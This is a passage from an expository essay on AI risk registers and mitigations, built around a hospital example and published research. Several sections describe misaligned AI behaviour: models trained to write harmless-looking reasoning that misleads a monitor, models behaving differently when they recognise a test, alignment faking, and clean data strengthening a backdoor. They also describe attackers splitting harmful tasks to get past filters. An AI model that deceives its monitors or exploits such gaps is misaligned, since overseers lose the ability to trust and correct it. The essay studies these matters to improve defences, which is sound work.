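Suppose the hospital group divides both scales at 0.5. Before the new encryption, the quantum entry has a low likelihood (0.3) and a high severity (0.8), so it is a medium risk. Afterwards, its severity is exactly 0.5. The entry drops to low if the group counts 0.5 as low, but if the group counts it as high, the entry stays at medium despite the $2 million spent. Another mitigation might change an entry's rating by lowering its likelihood from 0.51 to 0.49, a reduction hardly worth paying for.

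Adding cells and numbers to a risk matrix doesn't necessarily make it better at comparing mitigations. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a US Army matrix with five bands of likelihood and four of consequence. Each cell's score is 0.4 times the likelihood band plus 0.6 times the consequence band. Moving a catastrophic risk from "almost certain" to "almost never" lowers its score from 4.4 to 2.8. Moving a negligible risk the same distance lowers its score from 2.6 to 1.0. Both mitigations lower the score by 1.6 points, so an officer who ranked them by points would rate preventing a catastrophe and preventing a nuisance as equally useful. If the two bands were multiplied instead, preventing the catastrophe would lower the score by four times as many points as preventing the nuisance.

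### Cox's criticism

The best-known critique of these grids is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), which found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The matrices often give very different risks the same rating, and people who choose the bands may give the same risk opposite ratings. Cox also showed that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

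That last result is easy to reproduce. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, give Cox's example in a general form, in which severity and frequency always add up to a constant. Let the constant be 0.75, so that

*s* = 0.75 − *p*,

and use the two-by-two matrix with both scales divided at 0.5. A risk with a probability of 0.1 has a severity of 0.65, which makes it medium. Its actual size is 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065. A risk with a probability of 0.375 has a severity of 0.375, which makes it low. Its actual size is 0.141, more than twice as large.

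These two points are typical of the line. A risk on it is rated low only if its probability is between 0.25 and 0.5, and all such risks are larger than 0.125, while every medium risk is 0.125 or smaller. Someone who used the matrix to choose the larger of a low and a medium risk would therefore always be wrong, whereas someone who tossed a coin would be right half the time. This is what Cox meant by "worse than useless". It happens when likelihood falls as severity rises, which is common, partly because people have already worked hard to make the worst accidents rare.

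The cause is geometric. Doubling the severity and halving the likelihood leaves a risk the same size, so risks of equal size lie along a curve, while the cells of a matrix have straight sides. No arrangement of rectangles can follow the curve. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains how Cox worked out the best that a matrix can do. Cox set three requirements:

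- Every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green cell.
- A small increase in likelihood and severity should not take a risk straight from green to red.
- Risks of equal size should have the same colour, at least at the red and green extremes.

Only one three-by-three matrix in three colours satisfies all of them. Its left column and bottom row are green, its top right cell is red, and the other cells are yellow.

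Even this matrix is awkward for frontier technologies. If the group divides each scale into equal thirds, the quantum entry is green before anyone has bought encryption, because its likelihood of 0.3 puts it in the bottom row. A risk with a likelihood and a severity of 0.35 is yellow, though it is only about half as large as the quantum risk. Many of the worst risks are unlikely and extremely severe, so they would be in the green row with trivial ones.

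A partial solution is to make each band several times wider than the last. In the UK's National Risk Register, each band of likelihood is about five times the one below, so the scale can separate a chance of one in 1,000 from one in ten. If both scales multiply like this, risks of similar size lie along a diagonal, and a designer can colour the grid by diagonal. But the bands are still wide, so a mitigation could cut a risk to a third of its size without moving it to another cell.

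### In defence of matrices

It is less clear how much harm these errors do in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), the condition Cox warned about. Yet every real infection that the matrix rated medium was a larger risk than every one it rated low, although risks within the low category differed by a factor of 1,000. The matrix ranked a smaller risk above a larger one only when the researchers added invented infections from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices, but only to inform decisions.

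The defenders can draw another argument from the same data. To show that a matrix ranks two risks wrongly, a critic needs to know their true sizes, and estimates of those sizes also rest on judgment. Vatanpour and colleagues gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and a frequency of one in a million. They gave hepatitis G, which they considered very mild, a severity of 10 and a frequency of one in 100. Both risks therefore come to 0.1, though few patients would agree that they are equal. If the researchers had given HIV ten times the severity, its risk would have been ten times that of hepatitis G.

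Defenders also value matrices because they start discussions. A surgeon and a network engineer who put the same risk in different cells have to explain why, and the explanation may be more useful than the rating. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, studied ratings of public leisure activities and found that assessors could disagree enormously about the same hazard, even after long reflection. The disagreements came from different beliefs and worldviews, which people seldom acknowledged. A team therefore benefits from these disagreements only if it discusses the reasons for them instead of just averaging the ratings.

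Matrices don't make comparisons much easier either. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in which 2,699 people in the UK answered questions about flood risks, including which of two measures had reduced a risk more. In the first, people who saw a standard matrix answered an average of 7.6 of the 18 harder questions correctly, and people who read the same information as text answered 7.2, which is not a significant difference. The labels mattered much more. In the second experiment, each band was five times the one before. People who saw the bands numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 scored 7.6 on average, and those who saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625 scored 10.4. An organisation could easily relabel its matrix this way, though people who saw the second set of labels still got more than two-fifths of the questions wrong on average.

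Wolters Kluwer, which sells software and information to businesses, goes further. It suggests that teams map out how an accident could happen, find the controls that matter most, and check that those controls are reliable, instead of debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4. This seems right for a register of mitigations. The hospital group would learn more from checking which links still use the old encryption than from further debate about the risk's colour rating.

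### What experts think AI mitigations achieve

Most severe risks from AI have no record of real cases from which to estimate a mitigation's effect, so researchers have asked experts instead. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, bias, and weapons of mass destruction. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% of the experts agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective, and 62% to 87% agreed that independent audits before a model's release would be.

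These percentages measure how many experts agree that a measure helps, not how much it reduces risk. A measure that 90% of experts think helps might remove half the risk or a hundredth of it. The survey also asked experts to assume that the law would require each measure, that developers would carry it out well, and that competent regulators would supervise them. These are generous assumptions to copy into a register. Only about six of the 76 experts came from industry, where people would know most about the practical obstacles. Uuk and colleagues also chose the measures partly for their plausible connection to reducing risk, so it is not very surprising that most did well.

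A newer survey comes closer to measuring the size of the effect. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, people answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and then answer again. For each of 24 kinds of risk, experts in that area estimated how likely various levels of harm were between 2025 and 2030. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

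Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Without new measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing it. With those measures, they still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%. The table shows their average estimates for four of the most severe risks and the relative reductions calculated from those estimates.

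| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | With pragmatic measures | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | About 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | About 45% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | About 40% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | About 60% |

The experts apparently thought that sensible measures would remove about half of the danger. A risk owner can't use that figure for a particular mitigation, because Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked about a whole package of measures without specifying what was in it. They kept the description short to avoid steering the experts towards a particular number, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. They also didn't ask which mitigations would work. The larger reductions might mean that some risks are easier to mitigate,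 or only that those risks were rated higher to begin with.

The absolute figures are even less certain. Experts in a field often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records, and people who are worried about AI may be more likely to answer surveys about it. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they defined catastrophe much more strictly, in one case as 800 million deaths, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly. The relative reductions might be more reliable, since an expert who makes both estimates ten times too high still gets the ratio right. But people who have just heard that everyone will behave sensibly may feel obliged to give a lower number, whatever they think the measures would achieve.

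### Removing knowledge from a model

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can apply one mitigation and leave everything else unchanged. For example, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested data filtering (removing dangerous material before training a model). They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained one on ordinary text and the others on text without most of the documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. The stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, between 8% and 9% of all documents.

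The researchers measured the result with a multiple-choice test of related but fairly harmless biology, with four answers to each question. Guessing at random should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so a model could beat chance without knowing the biology. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer.

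The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on relevant scientific text. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this, over ten times more than the best methods that developers apply after training. Filtering helped much less when the researchers gave a model the relevant passage along with the question, because the model could read the answer there. A second safeguard, added after training, stopped models from using the passage this way but failed when the researchers also trained them further.

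Filtering seems to work less well against tendencies such as toxicity than against scientific knowledge. When other teams removed toxic and harmful text from their training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than ordinary ones. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works better on scientific knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources. A model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request, they suggest, and it may need some examples of bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. If they are right, filtering is a reasonable mitigation for an entry about weapons but a poor one for an entry about a model that pursues its own goals.

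The average effect of a filter can also hide its gaps. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. They left viral proteins out of the training data and then compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation between the two by 0.124 for viral proteins and hardly changed it for others. Most of that drop came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, for which the correlation fell by 0.342. It fell by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. An owner who read only the average might think the filter offered some protection against misuse involving influenza, when it offered almost none.

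Maiwald and colleagues also restored the lost performance with further training that cost at most about $80 in computing time, even for the largest model. They estimate that a similar attack on one of O'Brien and colleagues' models would cost about $50. Computing costs are therefore not much of a barrier in either case, but access to data might be. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the biology test and its accompanying texts belong to a larger collection that cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. Viral protein sequences, by contrast, are available in public databases.

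These results don't measure how many attacks a filter would prevent, which depends on who the attackers are. Suppose that 100 people a year try to misuse a model. Ninety are novices, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and ten are skilled, each with a 5% chance. The expected number of successes is 0.09 from the novices and 0.5 from the skilled attackers, or 0.59 in total. Suppose a filter then cuts a novice's chances by 80%, but skilled attackers can undo it. The total falls to 0.518, so the filter removes only 12% of the risk. If all the attackers were novices, the same filter, with the same laboratory result, would remove 80%.

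An AI model that recognises a test of a mitigation may behave differently in it, which makes the results harder to apply to real use. Researchers cannot test mitigations for engineered epidemics the way they can test a surgical checklist, by counting complications in thousands of real operations.

### Quantified models

Quantified risk models try to supply the missing step from a test result to a number of attacks. They break a risk into parts, estimate each part separately and combine the estimates. Wall describes how this would work for earthquakes. Geologists provide the average number and strength of earthquakes, and engineers and insurers provide the damage that each strength would cause. A computer then simulates the next 20 years many times and shows how often each total cost occurs.

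Simulation also avoids an error that can arise when likelihood and severity are each reduced to a single number. Suppose the hospital group considers two futures equally likely. If code-breaking computers stay rare, the likelihood of decryption is 0.1 and the severity is 0.2. If they become common, the likelihood is 0.5 and the severity is 0.8. Multiplying the average likelihood of 0.3 by the average severity of 0.5 gives a risk of 0.15. But the risk is 0.02 in the first future and 0.40 in the second, so the average risk is 0.21. Multiplying the averages understates the risk because likelihood and severity rise together.

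Whether a risk is tolerable depends on the decision maker's preferences, so even a complete set of simulated costs can't settle it. In Wall's example, a decision maker who regards any cost above 20 units as a loss, and feels losses much more keenly than gains, should pay for protection. Someone who regards only costs above about 28 units as a loss should do nothing, even though the earthquakes and the damage are the same. Wall concludes that a colour in a matrix is meaningless unless it reflects the decision maker's preferences. The hospital board's limit of 0.06 is also a preference, so evidence about encryption could not have determined it.

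Nuclear engineers developed the best-known method, probabilistic risk assessment, to trace how failures of valves, pumps and people could combine to damage a reactor. In 2025 Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues adapted it for AI. Assessors using their framework work through the paths by which an AI system could cause harm, and give each a band of likelihood and severity, along with the evidence and assumptions behind it. Other people can then see where they disagree. But many of the inputs are still expert opinion, because assessors have no data on a model's tendency to deceive people comparable to the failure records for pumps.

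Cybercrime is a more promising subject, because companies suffer attacks every day and insurers count the losses. Also in 2025, Steve Barrett, Malcolm Murray and colleagues built nine models of how AI could increase the harm from cyberattacks. They divided each attack into steps and asked experts how an AI system with a given test score would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the damage they cause. They put the same questions to language models acting as experts.

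An invented example shows what such a model can do. Suppose 50 criminal groups each make 20 attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and a success costs the victim $1 million. The expected loss is

50 × 20 × 0.02 × $1 million = $20 million.

AI then increases the number of groups by 20%, the attacks per group by 50% and the success rate by 25%. Together, these multiply the loss by 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.25 = 2.25, so it rises to $45 million. Suppose a safeguard completely stops AI from improving the success rate but doesn't affect the other two factors. The loss then falls to $36 million, so the safeguard removes only a fifth of the total loss and just over a third of what AI added. This could show a developer that it also needs to find out why AI is attracting new criminals.

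The total is much less reliable than the comparison between the loss with the safeguard and the loss without it. If each of the three multipliers could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, their product could easily be wrong by a factor of about 3.3 (2 to the power of √3). The $45 million might be $14 million or $150 million. But most of this uncertainty changes both losses by the same proportion, so the safeguard removes a fifth of the loss however many groups there are, as long as the 25% figure is right. That figure is the hardest to check, because it came from people's opinions about what a test score means for real attacks.

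### What to write in the residual-risk column

An owner can allow for all this by recording a range and the kind of evidence behind it. The head of information security might decide that the residual likelihood is between 0.05 and 0.2 and the severity between 0.4 and 0.6. The residual risk is then between 0.02 and 0.12. Even the highest figure is half of the original 0.24, a saving of $6 million, so the group should buy the encryption. But most of the range is above the board's limit of 0.06. The board could pay for more protection, or for work that would narrow the range, such as finding out which records travelled over the old links. It could also knowingly accept a risk that may be twice its limit.

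Developers who filter their training data are in a similar position. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training and did no visible damage, so a developer could reasonably adopt it without knowing how many attacks it would prevent. To decide that the filtered model is safe enough to release, the developer would need that number, or at least an upper limit on it. The third premise is sound for the decision to adopt the filter but weak for the decision to release the model. Yet according to the case for pairing, an organisation ends up with a level of risk that it both knows and has agreed to bear. The hospital board can agree to bear any risk up to 0.12, but it still won't know how much risk it has.

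## When risks and mitigations affect one another

The hospital group's board has to consider the other entries in its register as well as the quantum one. The fourth premise in the case for pairing is that owners can handle entries separately and then add them up. This can go wrong in five ways: one risk can trigger another, several mitigations can share a weakness, a mitigation can itself cause harm, an opponent can switch to an unprotected route, and many tolerable risks can add up to an intolerable total.

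### One risk triggers another

The hospital group has one entry for forged software updates and another for a diagnostic AI that misses tumours. Suppose that a forged update has a 10% chance of reaching the AI's computers in any year. In a year without one, the AI has a 5% chance of a serious run of missed tumours. In a year with one, the chance is 50%. The overall chance is then

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095.

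An owner who thinks only about ordinary causes, such as a new scanner, will write down 5%, about half the true figure. The owner may also not realise that replacing the signature schemes, which comes out of somebody else's budget, could remove almost half of the AI risk. The group has a 5% chance of facing both problems in the same year, not the roughly 1% found by multiplying the probabilities in the two entries (0.1 and 0.095), and the same incident team would have to deal with both.

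Nuclear engineers study such links with fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its causes, and event trees, which work forwards from a first fault to its possible outcomes. Ziosi and colleagues consider this kind of modelling still immature for frontier AI, where a single risk may involve many interacting scenarios. A register's owners can at least add a column listing the other entries that each risk might trigger. This takes a few minutes per row and would give the two risk owners in this example a reason to talk.

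### Mitigations that fail together

Common-cause failure occurs when several mitigations fail at once for the same reason. Suppose the hospital group protects its records with three layers: two-factor login, codes in place of names, and an alarm that goes off when someone copies many files. Each layer fails in 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, all three layers fail together in 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

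Now suppose that one administrator's account controls all three layers, and that a thief who takes over the account can switch them all off. If this accounts for a tenth of each layer's failures, it happens in 1% of attacks. In the other 99%, each layer fails about 9.1% of the time, which keeps its overall failure rate at 10%. The chance that all three fail is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.011,

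or about 1.1%, eleven times the figure for independent layers.

Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared account, so adding more layers controlled by that account hardly helps. A fourth such layer that also fails 10% of the time would lower the risk only from 1.07% to 1.01%. A layer that fails 30% of the time, but that the thief can't reach through the account, would lower it to 0.32%. A coverage matrix would not show this difference, because either layer would add a single mark.

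AI developers have no records of how often alignment techniques fail together, so Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, tried to work out the overlaps by argument. They judged which of seven general conditions might defeat each of seven techniques. To show why the overlaps matter, they calculated that ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together.

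The three cheapest techniques are training a model on human ratings, training it on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai found that these have much the same weaknesses. Five of the seven conditions, including a model pretending to be aligned during training, threaten all three. They found only one weakness common to debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes how a model internally represents ideas such as honesty. This makes the two a promising pair, although nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

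These judgments are tentative. Dung and Mai rule out deception and collusion between AIs as weaknesses of iterated amplification in their table, but write in their text that it may be prone to both. Two techniques with the same weakness also won't necessarily fail on the same occasion. A developer can therefore use the analysis to help choose layers that differ, but not to find a figure to replace the "tenth of failures" in the hospital example.

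Layers can also have a common weakness because the same people manage them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies how a typical AI company might use a coding agent on its own software. In their model, one policy function sets the rules for the developers, the agent, the code reviews and the monitoring. Over several months, busy staff grant exceptions, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken every control. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and have not confirmed that this happens at any particular company.

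### Mitigations that cause harm

In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener used "target risk" for the danger that a remedy is meant to reduce and "countervailing risk" for any danger that the remedy creates or worsens. They distinguished four kinds of tradeoff, according to whether the new harm is of the same type as the old one and whether it affects the same people.

| Kind of tradeoff | Type of harm | People affected | Hospital example |
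|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | Strict password rules lead staff to write passwords on notes, and a thief uses one to read patients' records |
| Risk substitution | Different | Same | Codes in place of names protect patients' privacy, but a nurse confuses two codes and gives a patient the wrong drug |
| Risk transfer | Same | Different | The group sells a scanner that can't run the new encryption to a small clinic, whose patients' records are then exposed |
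| Risk transformation | Different | Different | The incident team shuts down the network to stop a thief, and the diverted ambulances overwhelm another hospital |

Only the password example would affect the entry the owner is working on, because the new leaks would raise its residual risk. The drug error belongs in another entry, probably with another owner. The clinic's patients don't appear in the group's register, so selling the scanner looks like a complete success.

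A mitigation may still be worth using when it creates a countervailing risk, because that risk can sometimes be reduced too. Wristbands with barcodes would prevent most mix-ups between patients' codes, and the group could scrap the old scanner instead of selling it. But someone has to notice the new risk first, and the person best placed to notice it may be a nurse who has never seen the register.

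Mitigations for AI can interfere with one another too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring a model's written reasoning as an effective way to spot flaws. But if developers train the model to write harmless-looking reasoning, it can learn to mislead the monitor. A team that trains away alarming remarks could therefore weaken a safeguard that another team relies on.

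Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) treats regulation as a kind of technology, with its own benefits and harms. On this view, a new safety rule needs a risk assessment just as a new machine does.

### Clean data that strengthens poisoned data

Data poisoning means adding examples to a model's training data to teach it unwanted behaviour, sometimes in the form of a backdoor, which appears only when a prompt contains a particular cue. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can make a backdoor appear where there was none, although a developer who suspects poisoning might expect plenty of clean data to dilute the effect. In earlier studies, clean data had weakened the poison, made little difference, or confined the bad behaviour to prompts with the cue.

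Their main experiment used a harmless behaviour, answering in German. The team told a small language model to answer only in German, then had it write lists of numbers in response to prompts that all contained the same cue. The lists contained no German words, and a copy of the model trained only on them never answered in German. The team then added ordinary lists to the training data, which the model had written without the German instruction and in response to prompts without the cue. As the number of ordinary lists grew, the share of German answers to prompts with the cue rose from 0% to 72%. Training for longer on the first set of lists alone did not raise this share. Prompts without the cue never produced German.

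Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists help the model separate the task (writing lists) from the cue. In the poisoned data, the two always occur together, so either could be what goes with German, and the model mostly links German to the task. The clean lists show the task without German, which makes the cue the likelier explanation.

They found the same pattern with worse behaviour. When developers have to train a model on examples of cheating, they sometimes add an instruction that openly asks for it, hoping the model will then cheat only when asked. With this instruction as the cue, a model trained only on the cheating examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. When the team mixed in clean examples, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction, it hardly changed. The special instruction and the clean data each seem sensible,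 but together they produced a hidden fault.

The evidence comes from two small language models and a simple image classifier, all trained on data the researchers prepared. They did not test full retraining of larger language models, or the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. The misalignment figures come from the worst point in each training run. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated data usually weakened it or made no difference, so these results don't show that clean data is generally dangerous.

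Clarke and colleagues show that checking each batch of data separately may not be enough. One owner could test a suspicious batch and find that it does nothing, another could approve a clean batch, and a model trained on both could still have a backdoor. Somebody therefore has to test the model after it has trained on the final mixture, using prompts that resemble each source of data. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that identify where examples came from before mixing them, though they have not tested this.

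### Opponents who change their route

A thief blocked by one safeguard may try another way in, whereas a fire doesn't move to another building because the first has sprinklers. Suppose a thief has a 40% chance of getting the hospital group's records with a stolen password and a 30% chance with a forged update. Two-factor login cuts the first chance to 5%. The owner of the password entry records an improvement of 35 percentage points, but the thief switches to forged updates and still has a 30% chance, so the real improvement is 10 points. If the group had secured its updates first, that step alone would have gained nothing, because the thief would have kept using passwords. Securing both brings the chance down to 5%.

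Walter Enders and Todd Sandler (1993) found a similar pattern in terrorism. Airport metal detectors reduced hijackings but were followed by more hostage-taking of other kinds, and fortifying embassies was followed by more assassinations of officials elsewhere. Opponents don't always switch so easily, because they may lack the skills or money for a new method, and some give up. An owner can allow for switching by recording the opponent's next-best method beside each mitigation and estimating the residual risk assuming the opponent uses it.

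Attackers adapt quickly to AI developers' defenses. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers train models to resist known attacks while attackers look for new ones. One project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. An attacker can also divide a harmful task into steps that each look harmless, perhaps in separate conversations. A filter that checks one request at a time may then miss the harm.

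Where people may get around a rule, *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends preparing to cope with the harm as well as trying to prevent it. This is another reason for the hospital group to use codes instead of names.

### Layered defence

Defenders of registers can reply that sensible developers use more than one mitigation per risk. Bengio and colleagues recommend "defence-in-depth", the use of several independent safeguards so that if one fails, the others can still prevent harm. They compare this to the way vaccines, masks and hand-washing together limit an infectious disease. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter both questions and answers, and monitor for misuse.

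In a register, this means putting several mitigations in one cell and noting where each acts. This works better than a single mitigation, even when every layer is imperfect. However, the extra layers require more computing and staff, and they block more harmless requests. They are less useful against what Bengio and colleagues call systemic risks, such as widespread job losses, probably because there is no single harmful event to block.

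Independence is the difficult part of the definition. Suppose a doctor rechecks the scans that the diagnostic AI has cleared. People tend to trust automated systems too much, so the doctor may look less carefully because the AI found nothing. Carlucci and colleagues describe a similar problem in software, where a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation along with its code tends to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code. The hospital could make its two layers more independent by having the doctor read each scan before seeing the AI's result, but this would take more of the doctor's time.

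Layers of defense outside the AI system are more likely to be independent of those inside it. Bengio and colleagues include one such layer, controls on the materials needed for a biological attack. A trick that gets past a chatbot's filters doesn't also get past a chemical supplier's checks on its customers.

### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram shows the paths from a risk's causes to its consequences, which a table leaves out. The harmful event goes in the middle, with its causes fanning out to the left and its consequences to the right. Each mitigation appears as a barrier across the path it blocks.

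For the hospital group, the event might be "a thief reads patient records". The causes on the left are a quantum computer, a mathematical shortcut found by an AI, and a stolen password. Quantum-resistant encryption blocks the first two, and two-factor login blocks the third. The consequences on the right are blackmail, fines and a loss of patients' trust, and replacing names with codes makes blackmail harder. A director could see from the diagram that encryption does nothing about stolen passwords and that the group has little in place to reduce fines, which would not be visible in a table with all three mitigations in one cell.

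A bow-tie diagram takes perhaps an afternoon to draw with the right people, and each major event needs its own. Barriers on separate lines can still depend on the same administrator's account, but the diagram won't show this unless someone adds it. The method also needs a clear event at its center. Carlucci and colleagues decided against using bow-ties for loss of control over AI because people might lose control gradually, with no identifiable triggering event, and because the method traces accidents to the failure of individual parts.

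### System-theoretic hazard analysis

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed, looks for accidents that can happen even when no part has failed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) explains that every component in a control loop can operate properly and the system can still end in a loss. The analysis has four steps:

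1. List the losses to avoid and the dangerous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands going down and information coming back up.
3. For each command, ask whether harm could follow if someone gave it when they shouldn't, failed to give it, gave it too early or too late, or applied it for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out how each of these could happen, and set requirements to prevent it.

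*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies the method to three AI systems: one that warns doctors of possible sepsis in premature babies, one that sets insulin doses, and one that turns text into images. An audit of the sepsis model alone might find its accuracy acceptable, but the analysis also covers the doctor, who might trust a false alarm or misunderstand a correct one. If a hospital requires its doctors to follow the alarm, the AI is in effect controlling the doctor, even though it is called an adviser. An analyst can use the diagram to trace a wrong diagnosis to gaps in the data, a badly trained model or a doctor's misunderstanding, and then identify who can fix the problem.

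A company's register might list "shut down the agent" as a mitigation. In their analysis of the coding agent, Carlucci and colleagues asked when that command would arrive. If staff reviewed the agent's work only after it had finished, or if the company's approval procedure took too long, a shutdown that worked perfectly could still come too late. The register entry therefore also needs a time limit. Using a related method on published safety frameworks, the team found a named authority that could expand an AI's use but none that could restrict it. Companies may have an authority that can restrict use without mentioning it in public.

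STPA takes much more work than a table. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes safety engineering methods, which include STPA, as rigorous but labour-intensive. Rismani and colleagues drew nine control diagrams for their three systems. They met the insulin researchers every month for eight months, and for the image generator they held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. Different analysts may draw different diagrams and find different hazards. The method also doesn't show which hazards matter most. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank theirs because they lacked the data to estimate how likely or severe each one was.

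Few organisations would have the resources to do this for every row. The effort makes most sense for the parts of a system that many entries depend on, such as the hospital group's incident team or the administrator's account.

### When tolerable risks add up

None of these methods gives the hospital board a total for the whole register. Suppose the register has 20 entries, each with a 10% chance of a $25 million loss over ten years. On the group's scale, where a severity of 1 means $50 million, each entry has an exposure of 0.05, just within the board's limit of 0.06. The expected loss is $2.5 million per entry and $50 million in total, which the board might have rejected even though it approved each entry separately.

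Expected losses can be added up even when the risks are linked, as long as each estimate allows for the links. But the total doesn't show how likely a disaster is. Suppose a group faces 20 risks, each with a one-in-ten chance of causing a $25 million loss, and ten such losses would bankrupt it. If the risks are independent, the chance of bankruptcy is less than one in 100,000. If a single cause triggers either all 20 losses or none, the chance is one in ten. The expected loss is $50 million in both cases.

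Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers, in their safety frameworks, mostly accept risks one by one and either leave out the overall decision or don't explain it. In other fields, an organisation may add up weighted scores, or accept an increase in one risk if it has reduced others by at least as much, a principle engineers call "globally at least equivalent". *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025), which is based on nuclear risk assessment, reports the highest risk level found anywhere in the assessment, so that averaging can't hide the worst danger.

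The choice of rule can change the decision. Suppose the hospital group is comparing two versions of its diagnostic AI, with these invented risk scores:

| | Missed tumours | Worse results for some ethnic groups | Leaked scans | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Version B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Version A has the lower average, but version B has the lower maximum. If the group weights leaks three times as heavily as each other risk, A's average rises to 0.56 and B becomes better on both measures. The maximum has a drawback too, because adding ten more risks at 0.5 to version B would not change its result.

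There is no agreed rule for combining AI risks because they have no common unit. A cyberattack costs money, a biological weapon kills people, and manipulation erodes trust. People disagree about how much of one harm equals another, and more data won't settle that. The evidence is also uneven, so a combined score would mix measured losses from cybercrime with guesses about loss of control. The harms also affect different people. More accurate scans for most patients don't compensate the patients whose scans become less accurate, and a hospital can't defend unlawful discrimination by pointing to its strong encryption. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable.

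A board can avoid some of these difficulties by adding up only similar harms. It could set one limit for expected deaths and injuries and another for money, and list separately the outcomes it won't accept at all. It would still have to decide whether to use a mitigation that improves one total but worsens another. For example, replacing patients' names with codes might protect privacy but cause drug errors.

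The fourth premise is reasonable for a risk such as the theft of a computer from a reception area, which affects little else. It is much less reasonable for the hospital group's new technologies, because they depend on the same network and incident team, and the same thief may attack more than one of them.

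## Keeping the list complete and current

The hospital group could mitigate every risk in its register and still be harmed by one that isn't listed. The case for pairing rules this out with its fifth premise, which is that every risk that matters is on the list and the entries change as quickly as the technology does.

A register can fail this test in three ways, which need different remedies. In the worst case, nobody has thought of the risk, and only research can find it. Around 1930, refrigerator makers began to adopt chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) because these gases were neither flammable nor toxic. No register of the time could have listed damage to the ozone layer, a danger that Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland first described in 1974.

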